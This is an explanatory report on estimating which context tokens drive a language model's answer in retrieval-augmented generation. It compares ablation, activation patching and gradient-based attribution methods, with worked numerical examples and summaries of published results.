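# Gradient-based and attribution-patching estimates of which context tokens drove an answer

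## What it means for a context token to drive an answer

Context attribution is the task of finding which parts of a supplied text led a language model to its answer. It is needed mainly in retrieval-augmented generation, where a search system fetches passages for a question and a language model writes an answer from them. The model may read several thousand words and reply with a single date, and if the date is wrong, someone has to find out which words caused the error. The direct method is to edit part of the text, run the model again and check whether the answer changes. Gradients, which are already used to train language models, give an estimate of this effect with less computation.

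Suppose a reader asks when a bridge opened, and the search system returns two passages. Passage A says the bridge opened in 1932, and Passage B says the tunnel opened in 1936. The model answers 1936. Passage B is a near-miss passage, meaning it resembles the one needed but supports a wrong answer.

### From passages to an answer

The system pastes the passages into the prompt with the question and instructions, and the model reads all of it as one text. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, used a typical set-up. They split a document collection into passages of about 100 tokens, retrieved the five best matches for each question, numbered them, and told the model to use only those passages.

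Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A context token is a token from the text supplied with the question, and a passage is one retrieved stretch of that text. The model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, which a stack of layers then updates step by step. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) point out in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* that information passes between positions only through attention. The "1936" in passage B must therefore pass through attention to reach the position where the model writes its answer.

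Each layer contains several attention heads. For the position that is about to produce the answer, a head computes a score for every token up to that point, and a function named softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to one:

weight of token j = exp(score of j) ÷ sum of exp(score of k) over all tokens k

The head also computes a value for each token, which is a list of numbers to pass on. The head's output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its token's weight. After the last layer, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a logit, a raw number that is higher for likelier continuations, and a second softmax turns the logits into probabilities. A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each input number, showing how fast a chosen output number would change if that input changed by a tiny amount.

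### Support and cause

The passage "behind" an answer can mean a passage that supports it, which a reader needs to check the answer, or the passage that caused the model to give it, which an engineer needs to repair the system. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, named these two kinds of attribution corroborative and contributive. Their contributive sources were mostly training documents. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, applied the distinction to text in the prompt.

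In the bridge case, a search for support should find nothing, because neither passage supports the claim that the bridge opened in 1936. A search for the cause should still return B, which gives that year for the tunnel. Cohen-Wang and colleagues likewise point out that when a model misreads a fact, only the contributive search finds that fact.

Conversely, a document can support an answer without having influenced it, which is harder to notice. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked for Germany's capital. The model may answer "Berlin" from what it learned in training, then cite whichever document agrees. The paper therefore counts a citation as faithful only if the document was retrieved, supports the statement, and causally affected it. Wallat and colleagues found that up to 57% of citations failed the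 last condition, a failure they call post-rationalisation.

Later measurements are lower. In one of Khan and Bhuyan's cases, a model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four words of the model's answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon instead. This happened for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on web pages. They used a much smaller model than Wallat and colleagues, so the difference in method doesn't explain the whole gap between the studies. The test can detect a model attaching citations by matching words, but it can't show which passage, if any, produced "Heath Ledger".

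Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested the cause more directly by taking a value that appeared in both the answer and the passages, often a year, replacing it throughout the passages with a false one, and asking the question again. If the model then gave the false value, it had relied on the passages, and if it repeated the original, it had answered from memory. Across six models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could classify came from memory. Software that judges whether a passage implies a claim did no better than chance at telling these claims from the rest. An answer can therefore come from the model's training as well as from the passages, and checking whether the passages support it will not show which.

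This report uses "drive" in a causal sense. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) write in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* that tokens influence a model if removing them would substantially affect what it generates.

### The target score

An experiment on what caused an answer needs a target score to measure, and a common choice is the log-probability of the answer the model originally gave. After each change, the experimenter feeds that answer back in and measures its new probability, rather than letting the model write a new one. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) holds the answer fixed in this way and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens. In a full sentence about the bridge, most tokens repeat the question and only the year is in dispute, so it is usually better to score the year alone.

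Even then, "why 1936?" combines the questions of why the model produced a number, why that number was a year rather than a length in metres, why the year was in the twentieth century, and why it was that particular year. A single-token target mixes the reasons for all of these. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, showed this problem in an older model, GPT-2, which continued "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary gradient explanations usually singled out the word just before the prediction, which explains little beyond the "-ing". When Yin and Neubig instead explained why the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying", the word "dog" stood out. For "barking" rather than "walking", it was "stop".

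The remedy is a contrastive target, the difference between the logits of two answers:

target score = logit of "1936" − logit of "1932"

Suppose the prompt contains a heading, "Opening dates", that adds 2 to the logits of both "1936" and "1932". If the target is the logit of "1936", the heading has an effect of 2 and seems important. With the contrastive target, its effect is zero, which is correct because the heading raises both logits equally. The single-logit target can also miss tokens that matter. If passage A only raises the logit of "1932", it has no effect on the logit of "1936", even though it is the main evidence against the model's answer. Explaining why the model answered "1936" rather than "1932" therefore requires a target that includes both logits.

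The difference between two answers' logits equals the difference between their log-probabilities, because the softmax's normalising term is the same for both and cancels. A target score of 1.2 means the model assigns 1936 about 3.3 times the probability of 1932, since exp(1.2) ≈ 3.3. When the model answers wrongly, the score is usually the wrong answer's logit minus the right answer's, as in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Tan, Zhang and colleagues kept only failures with a difference above 1, partly because running a model at lower numerical precision can alone shift logit differences by about 0.5.

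Other scores work less well. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability, and that a log-probability hardly changes once the answer is nearly certain. The choice of score can also change the finding. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that in GPT-2 XL, the last token of a sentence's subject looked more important when scored by probability than by logit difference.

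The contrastive target has its own problem, which Heimersheim and Nanda also describe. Any change that simply damages the model pushes all its logits closer together, which shrinks the lead of whichever answer was ahead. A fall from 1.2 to 0 could mean that the change removed the evidence for 1936, or only that it broke the model. Looking at the two logits separately helps to tell which. The sign of the score also helps, because this kind of damage moves the score towards zero and is a poor explanation for a clear swing to 1932.

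### One head with numbers

Suppose a single attention head determines which of the two years the model gives, although a real model has hundreds or thousands of heads, stacked in layers. The head attends to the year in passage B, the year in passage A, and the words of the question, treated here as a single filler item. It gives no weight to the other words in the passages. Its scores for the three items are 1.79, 1.10 and 0. Their exponentials are about 6, 3 and 1, so the softmax yields weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

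Real values are long lists, but only their push along the direction "1936 minus 1932" matters for this target, and one number can express that. B's year has the value +4, A's year −4, and the filler 0. The target score is

0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × (−4) + 0.1 × 0 = 1.2

It is positive, so the model answers 1936. Before weighting, the two years have equal and opposite effects, but the head gives B twice the weight, so B's effect is larger.

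### The reference interventions

Ablation means removing or replacing part of the context, running the model again and measuring the change in the target score. Leave-one-out ablation does this for one part at a time. The effect of a part is the score with the full context minus the score without that part. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives this formula for log-probabilities. With a wrong-minus-right target, a positive effect means the part pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

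If passage B is deleted, the remaining weights must again add up to one, so the weight on A's year rises from 0.3 to 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75 and the weight on the filler rises from 0.1 to 0.25. The new score is 0.75 × (−4) = −3.0, and the model answers 1932. The effect of B is 1.2 − (−3.0) = 4.2. Deleting A instead leaves B's year with a weight of 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.86, and a score of about 3.4. A's effect is therefore about −2.2, which means that A reduced the model's preference for the wrong answer.

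Cutting tokens out of the context moves every later token to an earlier position, which can itself change the answer because models are sensitive to position. Liaw and colleagues instead multiply a token's term by zero in both the numerator and the denominator of the attention average, in every head of every layer. They show that this is equivalent to deleting the token while keeping all the others in place.

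Replacing a token keeps the length of the text but changes its content, and the result depends on the replacement. When Abbas and colleagues moved a year by 2 to 5 years, one mid-sized model answered from memory in 4.6% of cases, compared with 16.3% when they moved it by 120 to 200 years. The replacement must also cover every place the original appears. Their first version changed the text of the passages but not the titles, so a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" still contained the original year. Correcting this roughly halved the measured rates. Yin and Neubig set the token's embedding to zero instead of substituting another token.

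An experimenter can cut attention to a token by setting its attention score to minus infinity before the softmax. The score's exponential is then zero, so the token gets no weight and the other tokens' weights increase to compensate. Geva and colleagues introduced this method as attention knockout and used it to stop the final position from attending to chosen words across a band of neighbouring layers. The method leaves the text unchanged and blocks only one path by which information flows from it.

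Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from a run on a different input and measures the change in the target score. An activation is any intermediate result inside the model, such as a token's value in one head. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates the procedure with three runs. The first, on "The Eiffel Tower is in", leads to "Paris", and the experimenter saves its activations. The second, on "The Colosseum is in", leads to "Rome". The third repeats the Colosseum prompt with one activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation carried information about which landmark the prompt named. In the bridge example, the other input could be the same prompt with passage B reading "the tunnel opened in spring".

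These interventions give different results when applied to B in the invented head. The figures assume that a replacement token receives the same attention score as the original and that "spring" has a value of 0.

| Intervention | What changes in the head | New target score | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete passage B | A's year rises to weight 0.75 | −3.0 | 4.2 |
| Cut attention to B's year | A's year rises to weight 0.75 | −3.0 | 4.2 |
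| Replace "1936" in B with "1932" | B's value goes from +4 to −4 | −3.6 | 4.8 |
| Patch in B's value from the "spring" run | B's value goes from +4 to 0 | −1.2 | 2.4 |

All four interventions change the answer to 1932, but the largest effect is twice the smallest. Deleting B shifts its share of the attention to the other tokens, mostly to A. Patching B leaves its share at 0.6 but makes it contribute nothing. Replacing B makes it a second token that supports 1932. None of these is the true effect of B, and an estimate can be accurate for one and badly off for another. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), for example, found that gradient methods that did well when tested by patching did not do nearly as well when tested by setting activations to zero.

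Deleting B and cutting attention to it give the same result in the toy case because there is only one head, but they can differ in a full model. With many layers, attention can copy information about "1936" to the word "tunnel" or a word of the question early on, and the answer position can pick it up from there later. Cutting attention from the answer position to B's year may therefore change little. *Back to the Question* (2026), which studies misleading images, therefore runs two tests, one that blocks attention to the distractor from every later token and one that blocks it from text tokens only.

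What a patching experiment tests also depends on the direction of copying. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish copying activations from an altered prompt into the original run, which tests whether a component is necessary, from copying original activations into the altered run, which tests whether it is sufficient. If either of two components is enough to produce the answer, restoring one brings the answer back, but corrupting only one changes nothing. Some models have backup heads that take over when an experimenter disables the usual ones. According to Abbas and colleagues, deletion has a similar weakness, because the score barely drops if another passage or the model's memory can supply the same value, whichever source the model had relied on.

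### What the interventions cost

Leave-one-out needs one run of the model for each part of the context, plus one for the full context. This is manageable for a question with five passages, but the runs add up when each part is a single sentence. Contexts in the MuSiQue question set average about 94 sentences (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Attributing Response to Context*). Each run also takes longer when the context is longer, so the total work grows with the square of the number of sentences. The method is impractical for individual tokens. The prompts that Tan and colleagues took from GAIA2, a test for AI agents, average 12,374 tokens, and each failure would require that many runs.

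Computing a gradient takes one ordinary run and one backward pass. The backward pass, or backpropagation, works back through the calculation from the target score and produces the slopes for every token. It takes a fixed multiple of the compute used by a single run, however many tokens there are. An experimenter can also use the same pass to estimate the effects of many activation patches, a method called attribution patching.

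The saving applies to one target score at a time. Explaining every word in a long answer takes a backward pass for each word, which can erase the advantage. Li and colleagues estimate that MIRAGE, a gradient method that works token by token, takes over four times as much computation as removing each sentence in turn. Backward passes also take more memory than ordinary runs. Meanwhile, ablation needs less computation than it once did. *AttriBoT* (2024) combines several shortcuts, such as reusing stored calculations and substituting a smaller model for the large one.

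A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, but deleting a passage is a large change. Liaw and colleagues warn that extrapolating from the gradient at the full context can underestimate the effect of deletion.

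## Gradient size and gradient times input

For each context token, the backward pass returns one slope for every number in the token's embedding. Ranking the tokens requires reducing each list of slopes, which can be thousands long, to a single score. The gradient norm measures the overall size of the slopes. Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the results.

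### What the two scores measure

Let e be a token's embedding and g the gradient of the target score at that embedding. There are two common gradient norms, L1 and L2:

L1 norm = |g₁| + |g₂| + …

L2 norm = √(g₁² + g₂² + …)

gradient times input = g₁e₁ + g₂e₂ + …

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers. A token with gradient (3, −4) has an L1 norm of 7 and an L2 norm of 5. A token with gradient (6, 0) has 6 for both, so the two norms rank the tokens in opposite orders. If the first token's embedding is (2, 1), its gradient times input is 6 − 4 = 2. If the embedding is (1, 2), the result is 3 − 8 = −5, although the gradient's norms have not changed.

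The L2 norm is the fastest rate at which the target score can change when the embedding moves a tiny distance in any direction. The L1 norm is the equivalent rate when every number in the embedding may move up or down by the same tiny amount. *LongBEL* (2026), which describes a system for matching medical terms to database entries, uses the L2 norm and calls it "a local sensitivity measure".

Gradient times input estimates the effect of a specific large change, setting the embedding to zero. That change moves the embedding by −e. If the target score were a straight line with slope g, it would fall by g times e, which gives the first-order estimate

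score with the token − score with its embedding at zero ≈ gradient times input

Yin and Neubig measured the left-hand side directly by zeroing embeddings and rerunning the model. A positive result means the token raised the target score.

### Why sensitivity is not effect

In the bridge example, the target score is 0.6 times the value of B's year plus 0.3 times the value of A's year plus 0.1 times the value of the question words. If these values are the inputs and the attention weights stay fixed, the slope for each value is its weight.

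| Item | Value | Gradient norm | Gradient times input | Effect of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's year (1936) | +4 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| A's year (1932) | −4 | 0.3 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Question words | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

The norms of 0.6 for B and 0.3 for A suggest that the model relied on both passages, and twice as much on B. They cannot show that B moves the answer toward 1936 and A moves it away. The norm for B would still be 0.6 if its year had the value −4, like "1932", or 0, like "spring". An effect depends on the slope and on how far and in which direction the input moves, but the norm contains only the slope.

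Gradient times input gets both signs right. Its 2.4 for B equals the effect of patching in the value from the "spring" run, because the score is linear in the values when the attention weights are fixed. It is well below the 4.2 for deletion, which also shifts B's attention weight to A. In a real model the embedding also affects the attention scores, so the gradient at the embedding reflects some of this shift, but only for tiny changes.

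*Grad2Reward* (2026) found a practical benefit from keeping the gradient's direction. The method uses one language model to judge another's answers, then traces the verdict back to individual answer tokens so training can reward each one separately. Replacing the L2 norm with gradient times input raised the trained model's score from 38.0 to 44.5 on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, and from 40.0 to 43.5 on a set of science questions. This evidence is indirect because the scores measure the results of training, not agreement with ablation.

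### Contrastive gradients

Both scores also work with a contrastive target, such as the logit of "1936" minus the logit of "1932". The gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, so this takes only one backward pass.

The contrastive norm requires subtracting the two logits' gradients before taking the norm. Suppose the logit of 1936 has a slope of 0.3 with respect to the value of B's year, and the logit of 1932 has a slope of −0.3. The difference between the slopes is 0.6, so the correct contrastive norm is 0.6. Taking the norms first would give 0.3 for both, and their difference would be zero.

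Yin and Neubig introduced these contrastive versions in 2022. The contrastive norm can't show which of the two answers a token favors, because swapping the answers reverses the sign of every slope but leaves every norm unchanged. Yin and Neubig left the norms out of their user study for this reason. Their description of the norm as showing how much a token raises one answer's probability while lowering the other's is therefore too strong.

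Their main test used short sentences in which a known word decides the grammar. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for instance, "teenagers" rules out "herself". They ranked the words by each score and took the mean reciprocal rank of the deciding word, which is 1 if it always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. Random scores reached 0.58 for GPT-2.

| Method | Ordinary target | Contrastive target |
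|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Zeroing the embedding | 0.61 | 0.65 |

The gains are small, and they were less consistent on a second model, GPT-Neo. There, contrastive gradient times input scored 0.59, the same as random scores, while contrastive zeroing reached 0.71. When GPT-2 chose the wrong form, the contrastive target had no clear advantage. That result is hard to interpret because the test measures whether a method finds the word that should have determined the form, and a model that chose the wrong form may not have used that word.

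### MIRAGE

In *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024) used contrastive gradient norms to build MIRAGE, a three-step method for adding citations to answers.

1. **Find the answer tokens that depend on the context.** MIRAGE feeds the finished answer through the model with and without the passages. At each answer token it compares the two sets of next-token probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over the vocabulary of P(with) × log(P(with) ÷ P(without)). This is zero when the passages make no difference. MIRAGE keeps the tokens whose divergence is at least one standard deviation above the answer's mean. A calibrated version sets the threshold using examples that people have labelled.
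2. **Score the context tokens.** For each answer token it kept, MIRAGE finds what the model would have written there without the passages. The target score is the probability of the actual token minus the probability of this alternative, both computed with the passages present. Every context token's score is the L2 norm of the gradient.
3. **Turn the scores into citations.** MIRAGE keeps the three highest-scoring context tokens, or the top 5%, and looks up which passages they came from. A sentence cites every passage found this way for any of its tokens.

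Because the target in the second step uses probabilities, its gradient shrinks towards zero as the model becomes certain. If the model would have written the same token without the passages, the two probabilities cancel and every context token scores zero. The alternative token is the model's own guess without the passages, so it may be wrong.

Suppose the guess in the bridge case is 1932 and the two years share nearly all the probability. The scores for the years in B and A are then in the ratio 0.6 to 0.3, and the top-three rule cites both passages for the claim that the bridge opened in 1936, even though one of them gives the year as 1932.

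Qi and colleagues first tested MIRAGE on XOR-AttriQA, a set of short factual questions in five languages where people had marked which documents support each answer. They could use only the 1,144 of 4,720 test items for which they could get the model to reproduce the labelled answer. They mainly compared MIRAGE with TRUE, an 11-billion-parameter model that classifies whether a text implies a claim. TRUE matched the human labels 84.2% of the time when the text was machine-translated into English and 68.0% without translation. MIRAGE matched them 83.4% of the time with the top 5% rule and 86.7% with calibration.

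The second test used ELI5, a set of questions that call for long explanations, with five web documents per question. The baseline was self-citation, in which the model writes its own citations, and TRUE was the judge. The F1 score combines precision (the share of citations that were needed) with recall (the share of sentences that their citations supported).

| Model | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
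|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | Self-citation | 41.4 | 24.3 | 30.6 |
| Zephyr 7B | MIRAGE, top 5% | 44.7 | 46.5 | 45.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | Self-citation | 37.9 | 19.8 | 26.0 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | MIRAGE, top 5% | 26.2 | 29.1 | 27.6 |

MIRAGE clearly beat self-citation on Zephyr, but on LLaMA 2 it had higher recall and lower precision. The models wrote these answers in response to a prompt that asked for citations, and Qi and colleagues removed the citations before running MIRAGE. With an ordinary prompt, MIRAGE's F1 fell to 34.1 for Zephyr and 20.6 for LLaMA 2.

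Both tests measure support, although MIRAGE aims to find causes. In one of the paper's examples, a model wrote that entering a code on the keypad can prevent false alarms, but document 3 said only that entering the code stops a siren that has already gone off. Self-citation and TRUE both cited document 3, while MIRAGE cited nothing. Qi and colleagues count MIRAGE's result as a success because the document does not support the claim. But the model may well have misread document 3, and if so, a search for the cause should have returned it. Deleting the document and running the model again would help show whether it led to the claim.

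Later work supports MIRAGE's first step more than its gradient step. Abbas and colleagues tested how well different signals show whether a claim came from the passages or from memory. Comparing the model's predictions with and without the context gave an AUROC of 0.79 at the disputed token, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, but only 0.67 to 0.70 over the whole sentence. Checking individual answer tokens, as MIRAGE does, therefore seems sensible. In an earlier test, Li and colleagues compared full MIRAGE with removing each sentence in turn, using questions with a labelled source sentence. Removal was more accurate than MIRAGE and the other methods they tested, by about 10.7% on average.

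### From token scores to passage scores

MIRAGE cites a passage if it contains even one of the top tokens. Other methods give each passage a score by combining the scores of its tokens, and the rule they use can decide which passage comes first. Suppose the context holds three passages with these invented gradient norms:

- Passage B has 100 tokens. The year scores 0.6 and the rest score 0.003 each.
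- Passage C is irrelevant and has 400 tokens, which score 0.003 each.
- Passage D is irrelevant and has 20 tokens, which score 0.01 each.

| Rule | B | C | D | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.90 | 1.20 | 0.20 | C |
| Mean | 0.009 | 0.003 | 0.010 | D |
| Maximum | 0.6 | 0.003 | 0.01 | B |
| Mean of top 10 | 0.063 | 0.003 | 0.010 | B |

Summing gradient norms over a passage favors long passages, because norms are never negative and every extra token adds to the sum. A long passage can get the highest score from noise alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used this sum, with L1 norms, as the gradient baseline in their tests of attribution methods. Taking the mean removes the advantage but dilutes the effect of a single decisive token. Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023) averaged L1 norms over each part of a prompt in *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, and *Explaining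 the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages token scores to get sentence scores. If all passages are the same length, the sum and the mean rank them identically.

The maximum picks up a single decisive token, such as a year, but misses evidence spread over many words, and one noisy token can distort it. *GBC* (2026), which applies gradients to systems of several language models, defines both mean and maximum versions and argues that the maximum reduces noise from irrelevant tokens. The evidence is mixed. *Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens* (2025), which scores tokens with logits rather than gradients, found that replacing its own rule with the maximum lowered results by 0.69% to 19.16%, while the effect of the average varied by dataset.

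Averaging only the top k tokens is a compromise. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) tested this on the related problem of tracing an answer to training documents. In one experiment, averaging all tokens recovered 1% of the true sources, and averaging each document's top 10 tokens recovered 30%. Also changing the target score raised this to 100%, so the rule for combining tokens explained only some of the missed sources.

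For gradient times input, the sum has a justification that the other rules lack, because the sum of the token scores is exactly the first-order estimate of the effect of setting every embedding in a passage to zero at once. However, positive and negative scores can cancel. If one passage contained both years from the bridge example, its total would be 2.4 − 1.2 = 1.2, and with equal attention to the two years it would be zero. Zero would be a reasonable estimate for removing the whole passage, but it would hide the token that pushed the model towards 1936. Adding up the positive and negative scores separately keeps that token visible.

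In *Training a Utility-based Retriever Through Shared Context Attribution for Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2025) averaged gradient times input over each passage. Each question came with ten passages, including correct ones, misleading ones with altered facts, and irrelevant ones. The gradient method scored 50 to 59 out of 100 across three question sets for how useful its top-ranked passage was. Average attention scored about 30, and a method that removes random sets of passages scored 78 to 93. Xu and colleagues tried only the mean, so part of the gap between the gradient and removal methods may come from averaging and not from the gradient.

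Comparing scores between prompts is even harder. In *Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Large Language Models via Gradient-based Feature Attributions*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2023) found that relevant words scored lower when the examples in the prompt included worked reasoning. They suspected that the longer text had diluted the scores. *LongBEL* divides every score by the highest one in the same prompt, which puts all prompts on a common scale but makes every score depend on the highest-scoring token.

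That token may carry no evidence. Language models often give a lot of attention to the first token or to a separator, whatever the text says. Suppose the bridge prompt opens with a special marker that takes half the head's attention and has a value of 0. The gradient norms become 0.5 for the marker, 0.3 for B's year and 0.15 for A's. Dividing by the maximum gives B's year a score of 0.6, compared with 1 without the marker. The marker also takes one of the places under a top-three rule. Excluding tokens outside the passages before normalising fixes this case, but separators inside the passages can still cause the same problem. Gradient times input gives this marker a score of zero because its value is zero.

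## Attention times gradient

Attention times gradient multiplies an attention weight by the gradient of the target score with respect to that weight. Each result covers only the attention from one position to another in one head of one layer, whereas a gradient taken at a token's embedding covers every route by which the token can affect the answer. Papers often call the product a saliency score and treat it as a measure of how much information flows between the two positions.

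### The formula

The version that later studies reuse most comes from Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, who studied how older models such as GPT-2 XL pick up a task from examples in the prompt. A typical prompt held one review followed by "Sentiment: Positive", another followed by "Sentiment: Negative", and a new review for the model to label. For position i reading from position j in a given layer, their score is

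saliency(i, j) = | sum over heads of (weight on j × gradient of the loss with respect to that weight) |

The loss measures the model's error, usually as the negative log-probability of the right answer. Wang and colleagues then averaged the scores over groups of position pairs, such as all pairs in which the final position reads from a label word. The same averaging gives a flow from a passage to the answer:

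flow = sum of saliency(answer position, j) over the passage's tokens ÷ number of tokens in the passage

This average dilutes a single decisive token, as it does with gradient norms.

Using the loss as the target also shrinks every score as the answer's probability p rises, because the gradient of the loss contains the factor 1 − p. This factor is 0.5 when p is 0.5 and 0.01 when p is 0.99. It doesn't change the ranking of tokens within a prompt, but raw scores from different prompts are not comparable. The gradient of a contrastive target does not contain this factor.

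### What it estimates

Suppose an experimenter sets one attention weight, a, to zero and leaves the other weights as they are. If the target score were a straight line in a, with slope g, it would fall by a times g:

score − score with this weight at zero ≈ a × g

In the bridge example, the slope for each weight is the token's value, because the target score is the sum of each weight times its value. Attention times gradient is therefore 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 for B's year, −1.2 for A's year and 0 for the question words. Gradient times input gives the same results when the values are the inputs, because both methods multiply the same two numbers, but the results differ in a full model.

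No real head could produce the weights in this experiment. With B's weight at zero, the other two add up to only 0.4, whereas a softmax always gives a total of one. Attention knockout acts before the softmax, so the other weights grow to fill the gap. Let v be the token's value and o the head's output. Taking the token out leaves o − av, and dividing by 1 − a restores the total to one. The output therefore changes by

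(o − av) ÷ (1 − a) − o = a(o − v) ÷ (1 − a)

For B's year this is 0.6 × (1.2 − 4) ÷ 0.4 = −4.2, the same change in score as when the experimenter deletes B.

| Item | Weight | Value | Attention times gradient | Effect of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's year (1936) | 0.6 | +4 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| A's year (1932) | 0.3 | −4 | −1.2 | −2.23 |
| Question words | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | −0.13 |

The last two columns differ because attention times gradient compares a token's value with zero, while deletion compares it with what the head would read instead. That is m, the average value of the other tokens, weighted by attention, so the effect of deletion also equals a(v − m). For B's year, m is −3, and the effect is 0.6 × (4 + 3) = 4.2. The question words have a small negative effect despite a value of zero because they take a tenth of the attention away from two years that together favor 1936.

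Because the scores compare each value with zero, they can also change when no token's effect has changed. If the head added 1 to all three values, the scores would become 3.0, −0.9 and 0.1, but the effects of deletion would stay at 4.2, −2.23 and −0.13, because the added 1 cancels in v − m.

The backward pass already provides the values needed to correct this. If G is the attention-weighted average of the slopes in a head, then a(g − G) ÷ (1 − a) estimates the effect of masking the token in that head before the softmax. In the bridge example, G is 1.2 and the corrected scores match deletion exactly. In a full model, the corrected score is still only a first-order estimate of how later layers respond, and it becomes unstable as a approaches 1. The studies described below all use the uncorrected product.

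Wang and colleagues checked their scores with an intervention. They set entries of the attention matrix to zero so that label words could not attend to the text before them. Attention times gradient approximates the effect of this change, provided the remaining entries keep their values. Blocking this attention in the first five layers altered the models' outputs considerably, while blocking it in the last five, or isolating random other words, had little effect. This matches the scores, which were large for flows into the label words only in early layers. The result supports using the method to identify which layers matter, but it doesn't test whether the method ranks individual tokens correctly.

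### What absolute values hide

Absolute values, like gradient norms, don't show direction. In the bridge example, they are 2.4 for B's year and 1.2 for A's, although A pushed the model towards 1932.

The score also depends on whether the absolute value comes before or after the sum over heads. Suppose a second head also reads B's year but pushes the answer towards 1932, with a score of −2.4. Wang and colleagues' formula adds the heads first and gives 0. Taking absolute values first gives 4.8. The 0 is the better estimate of what happens if the experimenter sets both weights to zero, but it hides two large, opposing effects. Wang and colleagues report that both versions gave similar results in their experiments.

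In *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026) study models that write out long reasoning before answering. They take absolute values in each head so that positive and negative scores don't cancel when averaged over whole reasoning steps. They acknowledge that signed scores could reveal suppression, meaning text that lowers the probability of what the model writes next, but they leave this for future work. An engineer investigating a wrong answer often wants to find suppression, because the passage with the right answer may have made the error less likely without preventing it.

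### Positions and tokens

Attention times gradient scores positions, but after the first few layers a position also holds information about other tokens. Suppose an early layer copies "1936" from passage B to a word in the question, and a later layer reads it from there. In that later layer, the question word gets a high score and the year in B gets none. A measure of flow from passage to answer would miss B entirely, even though deleting B would change the answer.

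In *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave LLaMA-7B examples such as "wkc->0, fezffgghijk->1", in which the answer is 0 for strings of up to five characters and 1 for longer ones. In layer 14, the highest scores linked the final position to the example answers, the digits 0 and 1. Taken literally, this would mean that the model worked out the rule from the digits alone, which is impossible.

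Zheng and colleagues then copied the activations at those digits into a prompt that had different strings and random answers. When the strings used only the letters a and b, the model was 66% accurate, compared with 78% on a normal prompt and 50% by chance. The new prompt contained no information about the rule, so the copied activations must have carried information about the original strings. A high score for a digit therefore partly reflected the text before it.

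The same mixing can lead to an effect being assigned to the wrong passage. Positions in passage B can attend to an earlier passage A, so a late-layer score for a token in B may reflect information from A. Adding the scores from all layers doesn't solve this, because it counts the same information once when the model copies it to an intermediate position and again when the answer position attends to it. Gradient times input avoids the problem because it takes the gradient at the embeddings, before any mixing.

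### A test on long contexts

Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Long-Context Modeling from Context Denoising Perspective*, used attention times gradient to find the relevant parts of long contexts. Their formula multiplies each attention weight by the absolute value of its gradient, computed once, on the real input. They call the result the "Integrated Gradient score" and cite Wang and colleagues as the source of the technique. The name is a misnomer, because integrated gradients averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the real input. Their test contexts ran to 64,000 tokens, but they lacked the memory to compute the score on the longest ones.

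Their test used short invented stories hidden in long text, with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the model. In one story, Mary goes to the office, gets an apple, goes to the bathroom and drops the apple. The question is where the apple was before the place where she dropped it, and the model needs all four facts to answer "office". The context contained four kinds of text:

- **Supporting facts** are the sentences needed for the answer.
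- **Interference facts** are similar sentences about other objects, such as "Daniel picked up the football". There were one to two times as many of these as supporting facts, and at least one came after the last supporting fact.
- **Irrelevant documents** made up the rest of the length.
- **Low-frequency words** were a few emojis inserted at random.

Tang and colleagues compared attention times gradient with a measure based on attention alone, which checks how many tokens of each kind are among those a head attends to most. When the model answered correctly, attention favored the supporting facts, and when it answered wrongly, attention favored the interference facts. In both cases, much of the attention went to irrelevant text. The paper gives these shares, which appear to describe attention averaged over all heads:

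| Kind of text | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting facts | 20% | 13% |
| Interference facts | 9% | 15% |
| Irrelevant documents | 71% | 72% |

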